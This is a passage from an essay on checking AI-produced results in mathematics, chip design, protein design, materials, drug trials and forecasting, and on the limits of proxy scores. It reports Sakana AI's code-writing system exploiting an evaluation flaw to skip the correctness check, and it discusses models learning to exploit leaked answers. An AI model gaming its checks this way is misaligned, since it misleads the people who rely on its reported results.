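Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer, because the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The saving comes from reusing products such as p₅ in other entries.

A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks. Using Strassen's method at both levels to multiply two such matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. Mathematicians spent decades looking for a method of this kind that needed fewer. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, for matrices of complex numbers.

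It did this by improving a search program through 15 successive edits, and the improved program then found the method. The evaluator scored each search program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by how many of its runs reached that number. If two programs both got no lower than 49, the one that reached 49 in more runs scored higher.

Checking the answer is far easier. The method has 48 terms, one for each multiplication. Each term has 16 coefficients for the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 for the product, one for each entry. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to choose one entry from each of the three matrices. For each choice, the checker multiplies the three matching coefficients in every term and adds the 48 results. The sum must be 1 for the 64 choices where multiplying the first two entries gives part of the third, and 0 for all the others. The full check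 computes 48 × 4,096 = 196,608 products of three coefficients, which takes a laptop well under a second.

A matrix multiplication method is correct for all inputs if and only if it satisfies the Brent equations, which Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) set out in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*. Checking the equations is a short calculation that covers all of these inputs, whereas a software test suite covers only a sample.

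The search program works with approximate decimals, and some methods can come as close as you like to the right answer without ever being exact. A check that tolerated small errors would accept these methods, so AlphaEvolve's evaluator first rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses finding a method with 47 multiplications as an open problem, doesn't allow decimals. The check can show that a method is correct but not that it uses the fewest multiplications possible, so it can't settle whether a method with 47 exists.

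### Who got to 48 first, and what it is worth

DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as the first to find such a method, and Epoch AI agrees. But Moran and colleagues credit Igor Kaporin of the Russian Academy of Sciences with a 48-multiplication method for complex numbers, which he found using a conventional numerical search technique and published in 2024. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) also mentions his earlier result in a footnote.

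AlphaEvolve found a different method from Kaporin's. Dumas and colleagues had already converted AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that needs no complex numbers, and Moran and colleagues prove that Kaporin's can't be converted this way. Still, a person seems to have reached 48 multiplications first, without a language model. AlphaEvolve's overall record is more impressive than this result, since it also beat the best known methods for 13 other sizes of matrix.

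The number of multiplications is a proxy for speed. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the mathematics program Maple, counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's method and 318 in Strassen's, before either is simplified. The extra additions matter less if the entries are large blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using AlphaEvolve's method at all six levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications than using Strassen's. In practice, the ordinary method is usually fastest because it uses the computer's memory efficiently.

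According to the same post, Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. Those methods work only if ab always equals ba, which isn't true when a and b are blocks. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore a record only if the method must work even when ab and ba differ, a requirement that is easy to leave out of the specification. The count also doesn't measure accuracy, which matters because fast methods tend to magnify rounding errors. The 2026 paper by Dumas and colleagues gives a version with 48 multiplications that magnifies them less.

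### More problems with exact scores

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592.

Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports five more small improvements, this time for Ramsey numbers. One of these, R(3,13), is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 60 to 61 by finding a party of 60 with neither. Checking every group would mean going through 34,220 groups of three and about five trillion groups of 13. Good programs skip most of them, but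 an exact check can still take a lot of computation.

Someone also has to write the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often realized what they had left out of the specification only when they saw the first results.

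### Simulators and stopwatches

For many practical designs, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Google's data centres constantly assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, those processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the machines able to take each job, and a simulator scored the formula by replaying past workloads.

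When a search keeps the formula with the best score, it tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Suppose it tries 1,000 equally good formulas in a simulator whose errors follow a normal distribution. On average, the winner's score will overstate its quality by 3.2 standard deviations of the error. DeepMind therefore tested the chosen formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then measured the results across all of Google's machines. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is Google's own figure, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement, but the simulator seems to have been accurate enough to find a formula that works in practice.

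Timing a program on real hardware leaves out less than a simulation does. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for splitting the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini into smaller pieces, and the evaluator timed them on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. With these rules, the multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rules, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. A bad rule could only slow the multiplications, because the way they are split doesn't change the answer. DeepMind's paper gives several months as the time engineers would have needed for this work, while the company's announcement gives weeks.

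In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors (GPUs), with some programs reportedly running 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. People who tried the code soon found that some of it was slower than the standard versions. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

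This sort of flaw does more damage to a search for the highest score than to a pass-or-fail check. A real improvement might make a program 1.2 times as fast, while a program that skips the work might appear 100 times as fast. Even if only one candidate in 10,000 skips the work, it ranks first. A separate check on the answers has to be at least as hard to fool as the timer. When AlphaEvolve sped up another part of Google's AI code by 32%, DeepMind compared the new code's answers with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

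Google DeepMind has since reported gains on a wider range of problems. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The system also improved a model that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid, raising the share of problems for which the model found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. A program can check that a plan is feasible, meaning that it respects the grid's limits, but a feasible plan may not be the cheapest.

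Some of the other figures come from customers, such as a logistics company that reported 10.4% more efficient routes. These figures call for some caution because Google now sells the system. It became generally available in July 2026, according to the updated version of Google's post *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

Developers can also replace part of the simulation with proof. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) presented DeepMind work on algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Formal verification is attractive here because today's quantum computers are too small to run the most ambitious algorithms, so nobody can time them.

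### The dispute over AlphaChip

A simulated score is less useful if it doesn't predict the result that designers want. Critics have raised this problem about AlphaChip, a system that Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021. It places a chip's large components, which are mostly blocks of memory. Their positions affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use.

To find out how good a layout really is, engineers have to place the millions of smaller components and route all the wires, which can take commercial software many hours. That is too slow for a reward in reinforcement learning. AlphaChip was therefore trained to minimise a quick estimate,

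proxy cost = W + λC + γD

where W is the estimated wire length, C measures how crowded the wiring is and D how densely the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set the balance between them. The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours AlphaChip could produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all the key measures.

In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an attempt to reproduce the method and did not find the claimed advantage. They compared it with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. They also found that among layouts that scored well on the proxy, the score was a poor guide to the final results.

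Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method as *Nature* described it. The critics had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip learns from other chips before it starts on a new one. They had used one-twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. According to the reply, their test chips also didn't resemble modern ones.

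The critics answered some of these serious objections. A later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) covers tests that start from the pre-trained version Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing still did better, both on the proxy cost and on measures taken after the wires were in place, and used much less computing. It also did better on proxy cost and wire length in a test with 532 large components, although Google had said it used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500.

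The critics have the better public evidence. If simulated annealing gets a lower proxy cost, then AlphaChip isn't the best at optimising its own reward, whether or not that reward is a good measure of a layout. Google might get better results by pre-training on its own confidential designs. It has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, which shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what a well-run conventional program would have produced.

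### Chips that fail after they pass

A chip's logic also has to be right. Engineers look for mistakes by simulating the circuit before it is manufactured, but simulation is slow. A chip might run two billion cycles in a second. At 1,000 simulated cycles a second, which is optimistic for a large chip, reproducing that second would take 23 days. Engineers use special hardware to speed up simulation and formal proofs to check some parts, but they can still cover only a tiny share of what the chip will do.

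The Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification software, survey the chip industry every two years and have found that verification takes roughly half or more of the time on a typical project. Even so, only 14% of projects in the 2024 survey reported that their first manufactured chips needed no further round of manufacturing, down from 24% in 2022. Another round takes months and, with the most advanced processes, can cost tens of millions of dollars. The figures are self-reported, and some failures involve power or timing rather than logic. Still, the surveys suggest that checking a new chip takes about as much work as designing it, and that serious mistakes get through.

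Checking a change to an existing circuit is much easier because the old version can serve as the specification, as with the Bun port. For example, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still did the same job. Novikov and colleagues admit that the gain was modest, because software used later in the design process found the same saving by itself. In 2026 DeepMind reported that a more unusual circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve had gone into the next generation of TPUs.

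### Proteins that have to stick

In biology, simulation is often not accurate enough to show whether a design works, so researchers make the design and test it. A common task is to design a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. A model generates a shape and a sequence of amino acids intended to fold into it, and researchers use other models to filter out proposals that seem unlikely to fold or bind. They then order DNA for the remaining designs, use cells to produce the proteins, and measure whether the proteins bind to the target.

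Researchers now have to test far fewer designs. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues reported testing between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% worked. A year later Joseph Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs from a new model, RFdiffusion, for each of five targets, and 19% bound. Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that it had tested at most 20 antibodies designed by its model Chai-2 for each of 52 targets, and that 16% had bound.

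If every design had the average 16% chance of working, independently of the others, 20 tests per target would produce at least one success for 97% of targets. Chai reported a success for only half. Some targets must therefore be much easier than others, and a model would learn almost nothing from the half where every design failed.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. Watson and colleagues counted a design as a success if it bound clearly at a concentration of 10 micromolar. Many antibody drugs bind at around one nanomolar, which is 10,000 times lower. A protein can also pass because it binds to nearly everything, so careful laboratories test it against other proteins.

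It is hard to say whether these systems are superhuman, since people never designed antibodies by writing out sequences from intuition. Researchers injected animals with the target and collected the antibodies their immune systems produced, or screened billions of random variants. The new models replace much of that blind search. But most of their ability comes from protein structures that biologists had already determined, and the laboratory tests served mainly to select the designs that worked.

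### What the A-Lab made

An experiment can also go wrong when a person or program interprets the result. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses robots to make inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. The robots then measure the product by X-ray diffraction. The regularly arranged atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, producing a characteristic set of peaks. Software identifies the material from these peaks and, if the attempt failed, suggests another recipe.

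In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel, in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Some of the products were already known, and they thought the software had misidentified many of the others.

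The most common problem was disorder. Calculations had predicted crystals in which two kinds of metal atom sit in separate, regularly repeating positions, but in many known materials the same atoms are mixed at random over those positions. The ordered and disordered versions share their strongest diffraction peaks. The ordered version also has some extra peaks, but these can be very weak. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials.

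Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a human expert could analyse the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is fair for the robots, which ran hundreds of syntheses with little help. The critics' case is stronger on the claim of novelty, because it is based on the A-Lab's own measurements.

Running more samples would not have fixed this, and a model trained on the software's results would have learned to make known materials that looked new. A more careful measurement could distinguish the two versions, but it would take longer and probably need an expert, so the laboratory would process fewer samples.

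### From the test tube to the patient

Binding to a target is only a proxy for curing a disease. A commercial laboratory can produce a protein and test its binding for perhaps a few hundred dollars, and Chai reported going from design to results in under two weeks. Clinical trials are far slower and more expensive. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the main trials behind new drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million each. The drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 had all looked good in laboratory tests, but the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that only 7.9% could expect approval, and that successful ones took 10.5 years on average to be approved.

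An AI-designed drug has to go through the same process. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule against it. It selected the molecule in early 2021 and in June 2025 published the results of a mid-stage trial that followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group, but the groups were small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. After more than four years, the company had an encouraging result for one molecule and still needed a larger trial.

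Trials are slow, but they can be very hard to pass by luck. At the usual threshold, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help. Suppose 10% of the drugs tested really work and a trial detects 90% of those. Then 80% of the drugs that pass one trial work, by the formula in the first section. If regulators require two independent trials, the share rises to 99%. These figures assume that the trials measure the right thing.

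Doctors learned how much that assumption matters from a trial in the late 1980s. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that effectively suppressed the irregular beats. But when researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A model rewarded for steadier heartbeats would have learned to recommend these drugs even though they made patients more likely to die.

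### How much a cheap score can buy

The costs below are rough, but they differ by so much that the details hardly matter.

| Check | Cost per design | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent equations | Almost nothing | Under a second | Additions, memory use, rounding errors |
| Timing code on a chip | Usually cents or dollars | Seconds to hours | Whether the program did the work |
| Binding test | Hundreds of dollars | About two weeks | Effects in the body |
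| Main clinical trial | About $19 million | Years | Rare or late side effects |

Binding tests at $200 each would cost about $13 million for a training round of 64,000 designs. A large company could pay that, though it would have to wait weeks before the next round. Running a $19 million clinical trial on each design would cost $1.2 trillion, so nobody will use trials as a reward in this way, however good a check they are.

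The obvious answer is to use a cheaper score and more of it, but that runs out of steam surprisingly quickly. Suppose the quality of the designs follows a normal distribution, and so does the score, with a correlation of ρ between them. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of N designs can expect it to be better than the average design by

ρ × m(N)

standard deviations, where m(N) is how far the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. For 10 draws m is 1.54, for 1,000 it is 3.24 and for a million it is 4.86.

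If a proxy has a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the top-scoring of 1,000 designs is 0.97 standard deviations above average, and the top-scoring of a million is 1.46 above. Testing just 10 designs with a perfect check does better, at 1.54. With a correlation of 0.9, using the proxy to score 1,000 designs would give 2.9.

The quick score is often less reliable than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the score is as informative among the best designs as among the rest. Kahng's group found a poor relationship between the score and the real result in that range, and some of Sakana's top-scoring programs had avoided the check. Training would make this worse by shifting the designs towards those whose scores are too high.

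Developers can score a million designs by simulation, test a hundred of them in the laboratory, and use the results to improve the simulation before the next round. This works well if laboratory results arrive in two weeks. US regulators approve only around 50 new drugs in a typical year, so results from patients can correct laboratory scores only slowly.

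## Forecasts settled by later events

People can check a forecast without a laboratory or an expert. If someone names Ukraine's next prime minister a week before parliament votes, anyone who reads the news afterwards can see whether they were right. The check takes a minute, even if the forecast took a team of analysts a week. But it has to wait until the event happens, and the question must be precise enough that people agree on the answer.

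Most useful forecasts are probabilities, though, and one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be exactly right even if the day stays dry, since three in ten such days should be dry. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, another gives 90%, and it rains, the outcome favours the second by only 9 to 7.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters therefore average a score over many questions, most commonly the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

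If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster can avoid the first term on the right. The second is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by forecasting honestly. When the true chance is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5.

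Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic penalty used to train models to imitate text is another example. Neither formula uses human estimates of the probability, so a model that finds a better probability than any human did gets a better score on average. In principle, outcomes can therefore train a model to forecast better than people can.

Scores on settled forecasts are a noisy measure of skill. Suppose two forecasters answer the same independent questions, one has an expected score that is better by 0.01, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. After n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. An edge of 0.01 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is about 1,500. A test with that many questions would still miss the edge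 about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 3,100 questions.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting for thousands of events is slow, so most developers use events that have already happened. They can ask a language model to predict events from the months after the date of its latest training text, then check its answers against the known outcomes, which that text doesn't contain.

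Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed and gave a fairly small model news headlines from before that date. The model's reward was the negative of its Brier score. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each, because on a second pass it would have memorised the outcomes.

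Many versions of the usual reinforcement learning algorithm subtract the batch's average reward and then divide by the spread of the rewards, and this division pushed the model's forecasts towards certainty. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.03, and if it doesn't, 0.9 scores worse by 0.17. On average, 0.8 scores better by 0.01. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, and 0.9 scores better 80% of the time, so training favours 0.9. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

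Two later papers changed other parts of the method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic reward to train the model on questions generated from news, then tested it on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training instead of giving it headlines. The table gives Brier scores after training.

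| Experiment | Training questions | Test questions | Trained model | Best comparison model | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000 | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 293 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | Not compared |
| Afifi and colleagues, 2026 | 2,113 | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some sets of questions are much harder than others.

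The 2025 model clearly improved from its starting score of 0.215. Its lead of 0.011 over o1, then one of OpenAI's best models, was barely statistically significant. Another version's lead of 0.010 was not, which is about what the calculation above predicts for 1,265 questions. The market was well ahead of both. Simulated one-share bets against the market still made $52, because a bet can make money whenever the model is right about whether the price is too high or too low, even if its own forecast overshoots by a lot.

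The 2026 model in the second row improved from a score of 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, and beat a model seven times its size. This is the most impressive gain in the table, but there is no human score to compare it with.

Afifi and colleagues report that their model outscored every leading model they tested. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.002, which would take nearly 40,000 questions to confirm under the same assumptions. Both models would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The questions were hard because the researchers left out any that the market had nearly settled, and they hid the market price from the models. But the price itself scored 0.189.

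Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports a better result with a larger model. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a Metaculus scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models. Always answering 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training with it was more stable. The Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% on something that then happens.

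In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from outcomes by training one to search for news and forecast the same 1,028 events on several dates each. Its Brier score, in a version for questions with several possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then gave the trained and untrained models the articles that the other had found. Finding better articles accounted for a gain of 0.011 to 0.016, while turning the same articles into better probabilities accounted for about 0.06. More than half of the latter gain remained when the models saw no articles.

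So training seems mostly to have taught the model how confident to be, which is useful but is a different skill from noticing something everyone else missed. The trained model also remained well behind the crowd. On a geometric average, it assigned the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to reduce the noise by training on the market price instead of the result. A price of 0.7 is a much less noisy label than a 1 or a 0, but a model trained on it gets the best reward by agreeing with the crowd. This is imitation again, and it gives up the main advantage of training on outcomes, which can reward a forecast for being better than the market's.

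### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction sites.

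Calling the AI systems "indistinguishable" from superforecasters does not establish that they are equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the test of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, and a small real gap often produces such values in a limited sample. Cassi's 0.41 is more convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also notes that the superforecasters last submitted forecasts in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

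On questions from prediction sites, entrants also receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price by 11 August, and that none had reliably beaten it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten it either. Ranking above the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of skill, since an entrant could get close to them just by copying the price.

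Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and with that many entrants the winner has usually had some luck. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results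 to exhibition matches. Still, it is hard to explain three of the top five places by luck alone. AI systems now seem about as good as very strong human forecasters, and perhaps slightly better, on questions that resolve within a few months.

Training on outcomes may have had little to do with the bots' success. In March Mantic wrote that the most successful tournament systems combined general-purpose models with a research process, and that as far as it knew nobody had trained those models to forecast. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Cup, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, far too little to train a leading model. The experiments that did use outcomes as rewards mostly brought weaker models up to the level of stronger ones.

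### Answers that leak, and outcomes that come in bunches

Testing a model on past events works only if the model can't see how they turned out. Search engines can reveal outcomes because they return articles that publishers have updated since the date on the page. The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one of them asks whether something will happen by December. That question could have resolved early only if the event had happened, so the answer must be yes. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their 2025 test by using only those whose scheduled closing date had passed.

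A leaked answer does more harm in training than in a test, because training rewards the model most for finding it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. When they skipped the step that removes hints from the questions, training made the model worse at forecasting.

Filters help, but they also keep the model from reading some pages. Afifi's group blocked prediction sites, dropped pages dated after the forecast and had another model judge the rest. In one published example, about whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran, the filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open. Even small leaks matter when systems score close together. If 1.5% of questions leaked their answers and a model scored 0 on those instead of 0.2, its average would improve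 by 0.003, more than the lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

Asking only about events that have not happened yet removes this problem. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that resolve only after the model has answered, many of them within three to seven days. A developer who waits a week for each round of training can run about 50 rounds a year, which is workable, but only one if the questions take a year to resolve.

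Writing more questions doesn't necessarily produce more evidence. A single election can settle questions about who wins, by how much, which party controls the legislature and how the currency moves the next morning. If 1,500 questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 270 independent questions. Ye and colleagues tested their model on 797 combinations of event and date but correctly calculated the uncertainty from the 230 underlying events.

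### Forecasts that change the outcome, or never get one

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose depositors trust a model so much that if it announces a probability p that a bank will fail, the chance of failure becomes p. The expected score is then p(1 − p), which is zero, a perfect score, when p is 0 or 1. The model can therefore score perfectly either by announcing that the bank is safe or by announcing that it will fail and so causing the failure. Training on past events avoids this problem, since a new forecast can't change them. The problem would arise in live training if people acted on the forecasts.

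People mostly want forecasts to help them choose between options, but this often makes the forecasts impossible to check. If a government asks how two policies would affect crime and then adopts one, nobody can score the forecast for the other. Wrongly pessimistic forecasts are therefore less likely to be corrected than wrongly optimistic ones, because people tend not to try policies that are expected to fail. Even for the adopted policy, the outcome alone doesn't reveal the policy's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Randomised trials can estimate this effect by trying both options on many similar cases, but policies that apply to a whole economy can rarely be tested this way.

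Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026.

### Looking for contradictions

Some forecasting errors can be found without knowing the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of answers that cannot all be right. A team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

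Suppose the model gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving. At least one forecast is wrong, though nobody can tell which. Replacing both with 45% nevertheless improves the combined Brier score whatever happens:

| What happens to Argentina | 50% and 40% | 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the cup | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Survives the group but doesn't win | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Goes out in the group | 0.410 | 0.405 |

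The check has found a real mistake before any match is played, but it is easy to pass. The 2026 tournament had 48 teams, of which 32 survived the group stage. A model that gave every team a 1/48 chance of winning and a 2/3 chance of surviving the group stage would never contradict itself on these questions, even though its forecasts would use no information about individual teams. Consistency is another one-sided check, and a model rewarded for it alone could learn to give forecasts like these.

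Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 often contradicted itself, for example by forecasting that sporting records would get worse over time. They also tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, but Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. A search aimed at finding failures found up to nine times more. A beginner can spot these inconsistencies, so the check is useful even though no human can beat Leela. But it misses positions that Leela misjudges the same way after rotation, and these could account for most of its wrong evaluations.

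### From weeks to decades

A developer who can't train on long-range questions has to hope that skill on short-range ones carries over. Some evidence suggests that it does over months. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. In Ye's experiment, training on several dates per event instead of one improved forecasts most when the event was more than two weeks away. Neither result covers forecasts made a few years ahead.

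For longer horizons, researchers have had to check whether forecasts contradict each other instead of whether they came true. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model that Chandak's group trained on news questions, compares the model's forecasts for 2025 to 2028 before and after training. On one measure, violations of the rule that "A and B" can't be likelier than A fell by 75%. But the model got 46% worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and violations overall fell by only 15%. This is weak evidence that long-range forecasts improved, since forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

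Tournaments provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions ForecastBench has resolved so far skew towards its shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this. People's long-range forecasts have barely been tested either. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them.

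Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of a question people would like AI to answer: whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will have halved by 2040. An AI forecaster took five minutes to give a probability of 7%. Its answer included the caveat that the country doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so there may be no clear answer even in 2040. If there is one, and the rate hasn't halved, the result will favour a forecast of 7% over one of 20% by a ratio of 93 to 80, because the two forecasts gave that outcome probabilities of 93% and 80%.

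## People judging answers beyond their own expertise

A developer who can't wait until 2040 to score a forecast can ask people to judge its reasoning now. Developers already use human judgement this way for medical, legal and business advice, which usually has no automatic check either. But this can train a model to outperform its judges only if they recognise good answers that they could not have given themselves.

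### Choosing among four answers

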